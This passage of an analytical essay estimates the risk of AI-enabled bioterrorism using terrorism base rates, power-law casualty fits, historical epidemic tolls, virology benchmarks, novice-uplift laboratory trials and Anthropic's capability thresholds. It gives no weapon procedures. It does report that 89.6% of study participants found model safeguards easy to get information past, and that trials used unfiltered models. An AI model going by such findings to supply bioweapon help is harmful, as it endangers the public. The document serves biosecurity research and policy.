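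The two explanations imply different numbers of failures. If the second were true, there should have been about 60 failed attempts in the past 30 years, but START's database has only 13 individuals who pursued biological agents other than toxins, and few of them seem to have wanted an epidemic. This favors the first explanation, but not decisively, because some failures stay hidden and people who know they lack the skill may never start.

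The biosecurity practitioners whom Olvera interviewed also think that motive explains much of why such attacks are rare. An attacker can't aim a virus or control when it spreads, and vaccinating their own side first would give the plan away. For almost any goal, a bomb or a cyberattack works better, and AI makes those easier too. Terrorist groups seem to have reasoned similarly. According to Righetti, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which don't spread through the group's own supporters, and COVID-19 doesn't appear to have made either group more interested in biological weapons. David Manheim told Transformer that most people never turn to terrorism because they're busy.

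The thousands of biologists who graduate every year and harm no one are further evidence that motive is rare, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many of them could carry out a biological attack. Olvera obtained two estimates for the United States. Matt Sharkey of RAND put the number of capable people at 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, and higher if industry is included. Michael Montague, a biosecurity specialist, thought it was 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one laboratory stage is and whether colleagues would notice someone working at night.

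If 10,000 people have been capable for 20 years and none has caused an epidemic, the 95% upper bound on their yearly rate of doing so is about 15 per million. If only 50 have been capable, the bound is about 3,000 per million, or 0.3% a year. On Montague's numbers, the good behavior of skilled biologists is almost no evidence about what other people would do with the same skill. People who spend years earning a doctorate may also be less inclined to mass murder than the people AI would newly enable.

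The evidence that some people have had the motive but not the means comes from a few who clearly wanted to kill on a large scale. Experts whom Righetti interviewed thought that Aum Shinrikyo and Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician who mailed bombs in a campaign against industrial society, might have pursued viruses if modern biology had been available to them. Members of some extremist communities openly welcome the idea of a disease that would reduce the human population. Few who say this will ever act, but a lone attacker also has fewer allies to worry about infecting than al-Qaeda had. Amodei fears that AI could give people like these the ability to attack.

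The two explanations also overlap, because difficulty discourages people. Someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to begin than someone who expects three months and 20%. Righetti therefore doubles the attempt rate among graduates in his scenario with more capable AI. The factor of two is a guess, but probably a better one than leaving the rate unchanged.

On balance, the record suggests that very few people want to cause an epidemic and that some of them have lacked the means. If so, added skill would raise the risk from a low starting point. The size of the increase would depend on a group too small to show up clearly in any database.

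### Whether AI makes the past irrelevant

Almost everyone still relies on these rates to judge future risk, though one could object that they are uninformative because they all come from a world without capable AI. Without them, the relevant record would begin about four years ago, when chatbots came into wide use. Four years without an attack give a 95% upper bound of 53% a year and a Jeffreys estimate of 10%, and hardly anyone believes the risk is that high.

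The better response is to adjust the old rate for whatever has changed. Righetti starts from a 0.15% yearly chance of a lone-actor epidemic. He supposes that AI lets an additional 10% of science graduates rebuild a known virus and helps them plan an attack. He raises the success rates and the attempt rate to match, but leaves the chance that a released virus spreads unchanged, since AI in this scenario doesn't help anyone find a more contagious one. The yearly chance rises to about 1.0%. Readers who disagree with his assumptions about AI's effect can change those inputs and keep the rest.

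The objection is right that past data can't determine the size of the adjustment, and that more than attackers' skill may change. Terrorism tends to come in waves, and Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. News coverage of one biological plot might inspire others. Olvera adds that severe economic disruption could produce more people with a grievance, and that a pathogen able to target people by ancestry, if one ever became feasible, would appeal to attackers who now have no use for a disease. An analyst who starts from the Jeffreys estimate of 0.6% and thinks AI could multiply the risk by anything from 1 to 20 gets a range of 0.6% to 12% a year, so the choice between Laplace and Jeffreys matters little by comparison.

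## Casualty statistics and extrapolation to mass-casualty attacks

Base rates don't show how many people an attack would kill. No terrorist attack on record has killed 100,000 people, so some analysts estimate the chance of one from the death tolls of thousands of smaller attacks, which follow a pattern called a power law.

### How a power law works

Under a power law, the probability that an event is at least as large as x is

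P(X ≥ x) = (x/x_min)^−(α−1).

Here x_min is the size above which the pattern holds, and the exponent α determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. If x_min is 10 deaths and α is 2.4, about one in 630 (100^−1.4) of the attacks that kill at least 10 people will kill at least 1,000. The same share of attacks that kill at least 1,000 will kill at least 100,000, which is why people are tempted to use the formula to extrapolate.

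Many familiar quantities, such as human height, instead have a thin tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls so fast that values many times the average never appear. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) illustrates the difference with Americans' heights. If they followed a power law with roughly the true average, nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

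Analysts usually choose the α that makes the observed sizes most probable. For n events with sizes x₁ to xₙ, it is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min).

Five attacks with 10, 12, 15, 30 and 100 deaths give an α of 1 + 5/3.99, or about 2.25. Adding one attack with 2,749 deaths, the toll in New York on September 11, 2001, lowers α to 1.62. In a sample of hundreds, a single attack changes α much less. The analyst also has to choose x_min, often by trying many values and keeping the one whose fitted curve is closest to the data.

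When α is small, a few huge events account for much of the total harm. The average size is x_min × (α − 1)/(α − 2), so with a minimum of 10 deaths it is 35 at α = 2.4 and 60 at α = 2.2. At α = 2.4, one attack in 630 is at least 100 times the minimum size, and these attacks account for 16% of all deaths. At α = 2.2, one in 250 is that large, and they account for 40%. If α is 2 or less, the distribution has no finite average. The average of the recorded events then tends to keep rising as the record gets longer, because eventually an event occurs that is large enough to pull it up.

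### Fits to terrorist attacks

Clauset and colleagues studied a database of terrorist attacks since 1968, 9,101 of which killed someone. For the 547 attacks with at least 12 deaths, they estimated a power-law exponent (α) of 2.38. The pattern held despite large changes in world politics and in the weapons terrorists used.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used a later version of the dataset, with 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. September 11 killed almost six times as many people as the next largest attack, and they wanted to know whether it was a statistical outlier. They removed September 11 from the data, fitted curves to thousands of random resamples of the rest, and calculated how often attacks that large should occur.

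A simpler version of their calculation sets α at 2.4. An attack that kills at least 10 people then has a probability of (2,749/10)^−1.4, or 0.000385, of killing at least 2,749. There were 994 attacks with at least 10 deaths, so the expected number with at least 2,749 is 994 × 0.000385 = 0.38. The probability of at least one is 1 − e^−0.38, or about 32%.

Their full method gave 30% or 35%, depending on how they chose x_min. They also tried two curves that eventually fall faster than any power law. A stretched exponential gave 19%, and a log-normal, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, gave 11%. All three fitted the data acceptably, and a statistical test couldn't distinguish between them. Clauset and his earlier coauthors had rejected the log-normal in 2007, so the case for a true power law had weakened. But even a probability of 11% is too high to treat September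 11 as an outlier.

The choice of database adds uncertainty. The estimate using START's Global Terrorism Database, which has a broader definition of terrorism, was 53%, with a 90% interval from 12% to 85%.

Clauset and Woodard also made forecasts for 2012 to 2021. If the world continued to have about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, they put the chance of another attack on the scale of September 11 at 19% to 46%, depending on the curve. With 400 attacks a year the chance fell to 4% to 12%, and with 10,000 it rose to 64% to 94%. The forecast therefore depended more on the number of attacks than on the choice of curve. The decade's outcome could hardly show which curve was right, because at 2,000 attacks a year the probability of no such attack was 81% under the log-normal and 54% under the power law.

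### The case for expecting extremes

The main argument for using these curves is that thin-tailed models have done much worse. The deadly attacks in the 2007 paper killed an average of 4.35 people. If death tolls followed a standard thin-tailed curve, the exponential distribution, with that average, the chance that a given attack would kill 2,749 people would be e^−632, or less than 1 in 10^270. Clauset and colleagues also predicted deaths using another researcher's model, which was built to predict the number of attacks in each country, and it never predicted as many as 10 deaths from one attack.

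A power law would have given a better forecast even before September 11. Clauset and Woodard fitted one only to attacks before 1998, which were mostly international, and estimated a 48% chance of at least one attack as large as September 11 over the 40 years. An analyst who had done this in 1998 couldn't have predicted where or how the attack would happen, but would have had reason to take the possibility seriously.

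This is a good reason to reject thin-tailed models for terrorism, but a weaker reason to trust a power law for attacks far larger than any in the data, because all three heavy-tailed curves pass the same test.

### Extrapolating to 100,000 deaths

Small errors in α matter more the further an analyst extrapolates. Clauset and Woodard estimate α at 2.4 ± 0.1, so the table below shows twice that range. Its last column is based on a rate of about 25 attacks a year with at least 10 deaths each (994 attacks in 40 years).

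| α | An attack 100 times larger | An attack 10,000 times larger | Average wait for an attack with at least 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 250 times rarer | 63,000 times rarer | 2,500 years |
| 2.4 | 630 times rarer | 400,000 times rarer | 16,000 years |
| 2.6 | 1,600 times rarer | 2.5 million times rarer | 100,000 years |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of six for an attack 100 times larger and by a factor of 40 for one 10,000 times larger. Each further tenfold increase in size multiplies this factor by 2.5.

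The true uncertainty is larger than the table suggests. In the Global Terrorism Database, the best fit for α was 2.91, but many of the resamples gave about 2.4. Record-keeping can also change α. Clauset and colleagues found that α was around 2 until 1998 and about 2.5 afterwards, and they think it rose because the database began to include many more domestic attacks. Raising α from 2 to 2.5 means that an attack 10,000 times larger is a million times rarer, rather than 10,000 times rarer, so a change in what compilers count can shift the estimate a hundredfold.

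With α at 2.4, the yearly chance of a terrorist attack with at least 100,000 deaths is about 0.006%. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave an estimate about 50 times higher for a human-caused epidemic of that size. Part of the difference is that the survey's definition includes accidents and attacks by states. But the experts may also have been right to ignore a curve fitted almost entirely to bombings and shootings.

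### From bombs to epidemics

In the 2007 data, explosives and firearms account for 87% of the attacks that injured or killed anyone. Chemical and biological weapons together account for 0.2%, or 19 attacks, none of which was a deliberate epidemic. Clauset and Woodard fitted each weapon type separately and estimated a 2.3% chance of a chemical or biological attack on the scale of September 11 over 40 years, with an interval from zero to 8.5%.

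Analysts would have a stronger case for extrapolating from small attacks to enormous ones if the same process produced both. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) compares terrorism with earthquakes, which follow a power law and have the same physical cause at every size. Researchers are less sure what causes the pattern in terrorism. Clauset and his 2007 coauthors suggest that longer planning makes an attack deadlier but also gives the authorities more chances to stop it. If each extra stage of planning doubled the death toll, and 38% of plots survived each stage, death tolls would follow a power law with an α of 2.4. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) discusses a rival explanation, in which terrorist cells merge and break up until a few are very large, and larger cells carry out deadlier attacks.

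In both explanations, the death toll depends on how much planning or manpower the attackers put into the attack, but in an epidemic it depends mostly on what happens after the release. Starting from one case, the tenth round of infection has 1,024 cases if each infected person infects two others, and 59,049 if each infects three. Taleb (2020) points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that an epidemic's growth rate can have a thin tail even when its death toll has a very fat one.

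A contagious agent can also fail to spread. If each case leads to fewer than one other on average, the outbreak dies out, no matter how much work the attackers did. Attacks with contagious agents might therefore produce many death tolls near zero and a few in the millions, with little in between, a pattern that studying bombings could not reveal.

Even for bombings, the fit is evidence only about attacks of the sizes in the data. A toll of 100,000 is about 36 times the largest of these, which is 2,749 deaths. At 2,749 deaths, the power law already gives an attack three times the probability that the log-normal does, and the gap widens as the toll increases. The curve for conventional weapons must also bend downwards somewhere, since there is a limit to how many people a truck bomb can kill, but the limit for a contagious disease is much higher.

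The method also assumes that the process producing attacks doesn't change. The number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mainly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. An analyst can correct for a change in frequency by using a new number of attacks, as Clauset and Woodard did in their forecasts. A change in attackers' capabilities, which AI might cause, is harder to handle because it could alter the curve itself. Attacks may also cluster rather than occur independently. Independence was one of the assumptions that other statisticians questioned when they discussed the paper, as Paddock (2013) notes in the journal's *Editorial*.

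### Three estimates of extinction risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) extrapolated much further in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, where they estimated the chance that biological weapons would cause human extinction. They had no past cases to count, so they used three approaches and described the results as rough guesses.

| Approach | Main inputs | Chance of extinction per century |
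|---|---|---|
| Informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference | Median answers for the period to 2100 | 2% from an engineered pandemic, 0.05% from a natural one |
| Risky research on pathogens | A 0.016–0.8% yearly chance of a pandemic from accident or misuse, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that it leads to extinction | 0.00016–0.008% |
| Power laws | Past sizes of chemical and biological attacks, and of wars | 0.014% from terrorism, 0.005% from war |

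The estimates for deliberate or accidental human causes range from 0.00016% to 2%, a 12,500-fold difference. Averaging them would make little sense. The highest is the opinion of people who chose to attend a conference on catastrophes, and the second approach depends on a 1 in 10,000 figure that its authors call somewhat arbitrary.

Their power-law estimate for terrorism uses an exponent of 0.5, which corresponds to an α of 1.5. They assume one attack a year and calculate the chance that it kills more than five billion people as 5,000,000,000^−0.5, or 0.000014. They then assume that one in ten such disasters would eventually cause extinction, which gives a yearly risk of 0.0000014.

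That exponent matches the one Clauset and colleagues estimated from 19 chemical and biological attacks. The Tokyo sarin attack accounts for 5,012 of the roughly 5,200 casualties in those attacks, or 96%. Clauset and colleagues warn that the 5,012 figure is erroneously high. It also includes the injured, while the attack killed only 13 or 14 people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie therefore estimated the chance of a disease killing five billion people, about a million times the largest value in the data, from a curve that combines injuries and deaths and is shaped largely by one chemical attack.

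The standard error of that α is 0.2. Lowering α from 1.5 to 1.3 would raise the probability of more than five billion deaths almost ninetyfold, and raising it to 1.7 would lower the probability by about the same factor. The estimate for war is even less stable. It uses an exponent of 0.41, but the 2007 paper gives an α for wars that corresponds to 0.8, which would reduce the estimate by a factor of about 6,000.

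The same curve gives a less extreme result for smaller disasters. At one attack a year, the chance of an attack with at least 100,000 deaths is 100,000^−0.5, or 0.3% a year. This matches the median expert's answer in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey but does not corroborate it, because moving α by one standard error in either direction gives a range of 0.03% to 3%.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider their two lower estimates conservative because historical data don't account for future technology that could make biological weapons much easier to build. They may be right about the technology, but the estimates could still be too high for other reasons.

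The choice of approach affects policy. The paper considers spending $250 billion on health systems over a century to reduce extinction risk by 1%. If all future generations count, the cost per life-year is low under every approach. If future lives are discounted, each life-year costs $770 to $52,000 using the survey's range, and $110,000 to $16 million using the other two approaches. The paper treats anything below $100,000 per life-year as a reasonable purchase for a rich country's health system, so a government that discounts future lives would approve the spending only if it accepted the survey's estimates.

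### The sizes of past epidemics

Past epidemics are a better guide than bombings to how many people an attack with a contagious pathogen might kill. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) examines 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000, but the mean was 4.9 million. For epidemics above 200,000 deaths, the paper's fit corresponds to an α of about 1.6. At that value, an epidemic 100 times larger is about 17 times rarer, compared with 630 times for terrorist attacks.

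An α below 2 implies an infinite average, which is impossible because no disease can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore capped deaths at the world's population. With the cap, they estimated an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people. The average in the historical record is 13.9 million. Their estimate is higher because 2,500 years of history probably don't include the worst epidemic that could happen. Because old death tolls are unreliable, they also repeated the analysis 10,000 times, randomly changing every figure by up to 20% each time, and the tail stayed just as heavy.

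That check doesn't show that the tail is a power law. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, generated 72 artificial epidemics from a log-normal distribution, which has a finite average without any cap, and they passed the same tests as the real ones. He also found that the fitted exponent kept rising as he raised the minimum size, as it would with log-normal data. A power law described the 21 epidemics above 350,000 deaths well enough, but the log-normal fitted significantly better once he included smaller ones. The objection matters most for the largest disasters, because the two curves are close over most of the record but diverge at the extreme.

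Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, measured an epidemic's intensity as deaths per year as a share of the world's population. They used 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, with known death tolls for 182, and left out later ones because vaccines and modern treatments had changed how epidemics end. Their tail corresponds to an α of about 1.7, close to Cirillo and Taleb's, but they let the rate of epidemics vary over time, and it had varied ninefold. In the paper as first published, they estimated that the average wait for an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was 91 years around 1918 and is 400 years today, even though they assumed that the distribution of intensities had never changed. The journal later issued *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), so these waiting times are more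 useful for illustrating how much the rate matters than as forecasts.

In an earlier conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended their curve to a pandemic that would kill most of humanity and estimated the average wait at less than 12,000 years. They assumed that a vaccine or treatment would take a year to arrive. Their data include nothing close to such a pandemic, so this figure has the same weakness as an estimate of five billion deaths based on 19 attacks.

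An analyst could multiply the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic by these historical death tolls to estimate expected deaths per year. At a probability of 0.3%, using Cirillo and Taleb's average of 20.1 million deaths instead of the minimum of 100,000 would raise the estimate from 300 to about 60,000. The larger figure assumes that epidemics people start would resemble the worst natural ones, most of which struck before modern medicine. Attackers might fail to release anything that spreads well, but they might also choose a disease because it is unusually deadly. Righetti's damage term has to account for both possibilities, and the curve chosen for it can matter as much as the probability of an attack.

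## Capability tests, laboratory trials and trend curves

The attackers in the historical record didn't have AI. To find out what it might change, developers and safety researchers test AI models and plot their scores over time. Rising scores mean a greater risk to society only if better answers make novices more capable, more people could then carry out an attack, and some of them try. Researchers have often tested how well models answer questions, but they have run only a few studies of whether novices work better with a model, including one large laboratory trial. Nobody has directly tested whether AI increases the number of people who could carry out an attack, or the number of attacks.

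### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 troubleshooting questions, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI models for science. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material.

Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test. OpenAI's o3 outperformed them even on questions in their own specialties. By May 2026 the latest models scored 55% to 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists.

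The expert score of 22% reflects a harsh question format. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, explain that each question lists between four and ten statements and asks for all the correct ones. If a question has five statements and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong, someone who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time will get 22% of the questions right (0.74^5), while someone who is correct 90% of the time will get 59% right. The models do outperform the experts, but by less on individual judgments than the overall scores suggest.

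The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't consult colleagues, look at the cells again or repeat the experiment, as they could in a laboratory. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI model's developers, acknowledges that the test doesn't directly measure how much a model improves its user's experiments.

Other tests show a similar trend. Justen (2025) compared 27 LLMs on eight biology benchmarks, or standard sets of questions, covering virology, genetics, molecular biology and biosecurity. *Reasoning4Sciences* reports that several models matched or beat experts on the biology questions in two widely used benchmarks.

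Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial, writes in a post for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) that companies could until recently cite models' failure to match experts on these benchmarks as evidence against serious risk. They no longer can, because models now outscore experts on most of them. A low score was fairly good evidence of safety, because a model that can't answer a question is unlikely to teach someone else the answer. But a user who gets a correct answer still has to understand it and carry it out, so a high score is weaker evidence of danger.

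### Novices at a computer

In an early study, RAND researchers (2024) had teams plan biological attacks with or without an LLM. Experts judged the plans and found no significant difference in viability. But the models were much weaker than today's, and a written plan doesn't show whether the team could carry it out.

Zhang and colleagues gave novices harder problems and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Some novices could use several LLMs, while others had only the internet. Across eight sets of tasks, the novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that accuracy was about 5% without LLMs and 17% with them, a raw ratio closer to 3.4.

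They beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores for comparison. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 28% and the experts scored 22%. However, only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks, so a few unusually able or diligent participants could have affected the results.

The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. A novice may ask a vague question or reject a correct answer. A benchmark score can therefore overstate how much a model helps a beginner, even when the task involves no laboratory work. The safeguards did little to hinder participants, since 89.6% reported little difficulty obtaining information that could be misused.

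### The Active Site trial

The largest test of novices in a laboratory is Active Site's randomized trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Earlier public laboratory studies had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks. This trial had 153 participants, who could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, but about half came from biological fields, so they weren't representative of the general public.

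The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The LLM group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs before being assigned to a group.

For the three core tasks, participants had to learn to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. There were also two supporting tasks. The staff gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant items. Assessors didn't know which group had produced the samples.

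| Outcome | LLM and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) |

The difference in completing the core tasks, the main outcome, could easily be due to chance. The difference in growing cells was statistically significant only among participants who attended regularly. That comparison is less reliable than the comparison of all participants, because those who kept attending with an LLM may differ from those who kept attending without one.

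The LLM group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and reached the goal for growing cells about six days sooner. To make more use of this partial evidence, Hong and colleagues combined the results for all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that an LLM makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval ranges from a modest reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is better treated as a hypothesis for the next trial than as a confirmed effect.

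The same model's estimate of the effect on the core tasks is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. It would therefore also be wrong to multiply together a factor of 1.4 for each of the three core tasks and conclude that an LLM almost triples the chance of finishing them all.

### How much the trial could have detected

The team had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that specialists and superforecasters also expected more participants to succeed than did. Only nine people finished, so one or two more successes in either group would have noticeably changed the comparison.

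Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Given the internet group's completion rate of 6.6%, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would raise the rate to about 12%, and 73% power to detect a tripling, which would raise it to about 17.5%. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence against a smaller benefit.

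A smaller benefit could still matter because many people might receive it. If AI enabled another 1% of the 20 million graduates in Righetti's estimate to do this laboratory work, 200,000 more people could do it. But a trial would need roughly 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point rise from 6.6% to 7.6%.

The trial could also have made the work look too easy. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to acquire materials. Some tasks were simplified, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. Completing all three didn't show that someone could set up a laboratory or carry out an attack.

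### Bad advice or unskilled hands

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, SecureBio and RAND, November 2026) used participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks to investigate whether novices with LLMs failed because they lacked manual skill or because the LLMs gave them bad advice. Better models might help novices a lot if the problem was bad advice, but might not help much if it was manual skill.

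Rodriguez and colleagues concentrated on the DNA assembly task. Of the 60 people in the LLM group who requested materials, the original analysis recorded 56 as requesting the right ones, and only 12 completed the task. Many had requested several possible materials and then used the wrong ones, so fewer people failed at the bench than these figures suggested. Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 people who used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate among people with a workable design was therefore 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% obtained by counting all 56.

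The 41% figure may be too high for novices in general, since people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, the trial now looks like weaker evidence for the tacit-knowledge barrier, because some of what looked like poor technique was the result of bad information. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better.

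This makes the trial's age important. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their result to estimate the worst that current AI could do. But the newer analysis tested the models' advice, not people following it. Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them most, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like, which improved written advice doesn't do.

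Trials will probably always lag behind the models. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. In his METR post, Righetti proposes running a large trial about twice a year and using the results to check what benchmark scores mean. That would work only for models that companies can restrict after release, which they can't do with models that anyone can download and keep.

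### From laboratory skill to attacks

Suppose again that AI enables another 200,000 graduates to do the laboratory work. At Righetti's rate of 0.03 serious attempts per million graduates a year, they would make about one attempt every 170 years. Righetti thinks the top of his survey's range, 100 per million, is too high, but at that rate they would make 20 attempts a year. The same laboratory result can therefore imply a very small or very large increase in attempts, depending on the rate assumed.

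A better trial can't narrow that range, because testing whether volunteers can make a harmless virus doesn't measure how many people want to release a dangerous one. Researchers also can't simply make the laboratory work more realistic, because experiments that developed parts of a biological weapon to measure AI's help would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Hindustan Times.

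### How Anthropic judges its models

Companies have to decide on safeguards without waiting for this evidence. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, describes CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known weapons with catastrophic potential and use them. CB-2 concerns novel weapons.

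Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), published in September, and therefore gives it extra biological safeguards. The company made the same two judgments about Opus 5 in July.

The CB-1 judgment can be reconciled with the Active Site trial, which found no significant benefit for novices. Opus 5.5 is more than a year newer than most of the models in the trial, and "treat as" implies a precaution rather than a proven capability. A company that waited for a conclusive trial would release several models in the meantime. It is reasonable to act before the evidence is conclusive, because unnecessary safeguards mostly inconvenience legitimate biologists, while missing ones could contribute to deaths.

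For CB-2, Anthropic relies heavily on studies of experts. Hindustan Times reports that people with doctorates who used Anthropic's Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and wrote better laboratory plans than people using only the internet. Yet every plan contained critical errors. The models also encouraged experts to pursue unworkable ideas, and one evaluator said Mythos had suggested steps that "would actually guarantee failure."

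Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 largely by comparing it with an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. The two differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. This approach saves work, but a mistake about Mythos 5.1 would carry over to Opus 5.5. The margin below CB-2 may also be thin. In June, Anthropic called its CB-2 judgment on Mythos 5 much less clear than those on previous models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted that the assessment depends heavily on labor-intensive studies with people, which are hard to repeat for every release.

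Whether a model meets a capability threshold also depends on how the threshold is worded. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to refer to helping moderately resourced, expert-backed teams. The 2026 version requires a model to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording seems harder to meet. The same model could meet the old threshold on some readings but fall below the new one.

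Anthropic makes a threshold judgment without reconstructing an attack, as in a case study, or estimating how often one will happen, as in a probability forecast. Its CB-1 judgment could be correct whether AI raises the yearly chance of an attack by 1% or multiplies it by ten. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) call capability an imperfect proxy for risk and warn that capability thresholds can contain an unstated decision about how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic makes such a decision when it chooses which abilities require more safeguards, but it doesn't give a number that outsiders could dispute.

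### Reading the trend curves

Skill on a test does not necessarily carry over to the laboratory, though people who extrapolate from benchmark curves often assume it does. The clearest warning against this assumption is the Active Site trial, in which slightly fewer participants completed the core tasks with o3 than without it, even though o3 had outscored nearly all the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found a similar gap among trained scientists, who use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

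Benchmark curves also flatten once models answer nearly every question, even if the models' abilities keep improving. Researchers then write a harder test, and joining the old curve to the new one can make it look as if progress has stopped or reversed.

Some of the newer tests are closer to everyday laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real research decisions and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the knowledge. An experienced scientist might supply that hint without thinking, while a novice wouldn't know what to say. The criteria are based on what the laboratory actually decided, so an agent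 could lose points for a different but sensible choice.

OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, because tests built from the charts and images in published papers may leave out the ambiguity of ordinary results. The tasks test interpretation, so a model can do well on them without performing any physical lab work.

Doubters have made the opposite mistake, treating a current weakness of AI as a permanent one. Any argument in 2024 that relied on models being worse than virologists at troubleshooting no longer held by 2025. The trial also surprised people who thought novices couldn't learn delicate techniques without a teacher. More than half of the internet-only group grew cells, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge”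 Barrier*, SecureBio's Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

Skeptics can still argue that novices will struggle to finish a long laboratory project, even if AI helps them answer questions or learn one technique. Active Site scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026. If newer models give better advice and novices still rarely finish, the evidence that laboratory work is a barrier will be much stronger than it was after the first trial. If many more novices finish, skeptics will have to rely mainly on other obstacles, such as getting materials, avoiding detection and having a motive to attack.

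## Surveys of experts and forecasters

Estimating the chance of an AI-enabled epidemic requires combining evidence from laboratory trials and past attacks with guesses about who will attempt an attack and who will get caught. In a survey, each respondent weighs the evidence they know and gives a probability. The result also depends on how the survey designers word the question and combine the answers.

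### From opinions to a probability

Nobody can score a forecast without knowing what would make it right. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) asked security experts for the probability of a major biological terrorist attack "that inflicts numerous fatalities", but didn't say how many deaths counted as numerous. One respondent might have counted an attack like the anthrax letters, which killed five people, while another was thinking of thousands of deaths.

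Forecasters avoid this problem by writing resolution criteria, which are rules for deciding afterwards whether an event happened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), participants predicted how often a pathogen would escape from a laboratory and kill at least 1,000 people. Investigators may never agree on where an outbreak came from, so a panel of experts will judge each one (Williams, *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*). If the panel puts the chance of a laboratory escape at 30%, the outbreak counts as 0.3 of an event.

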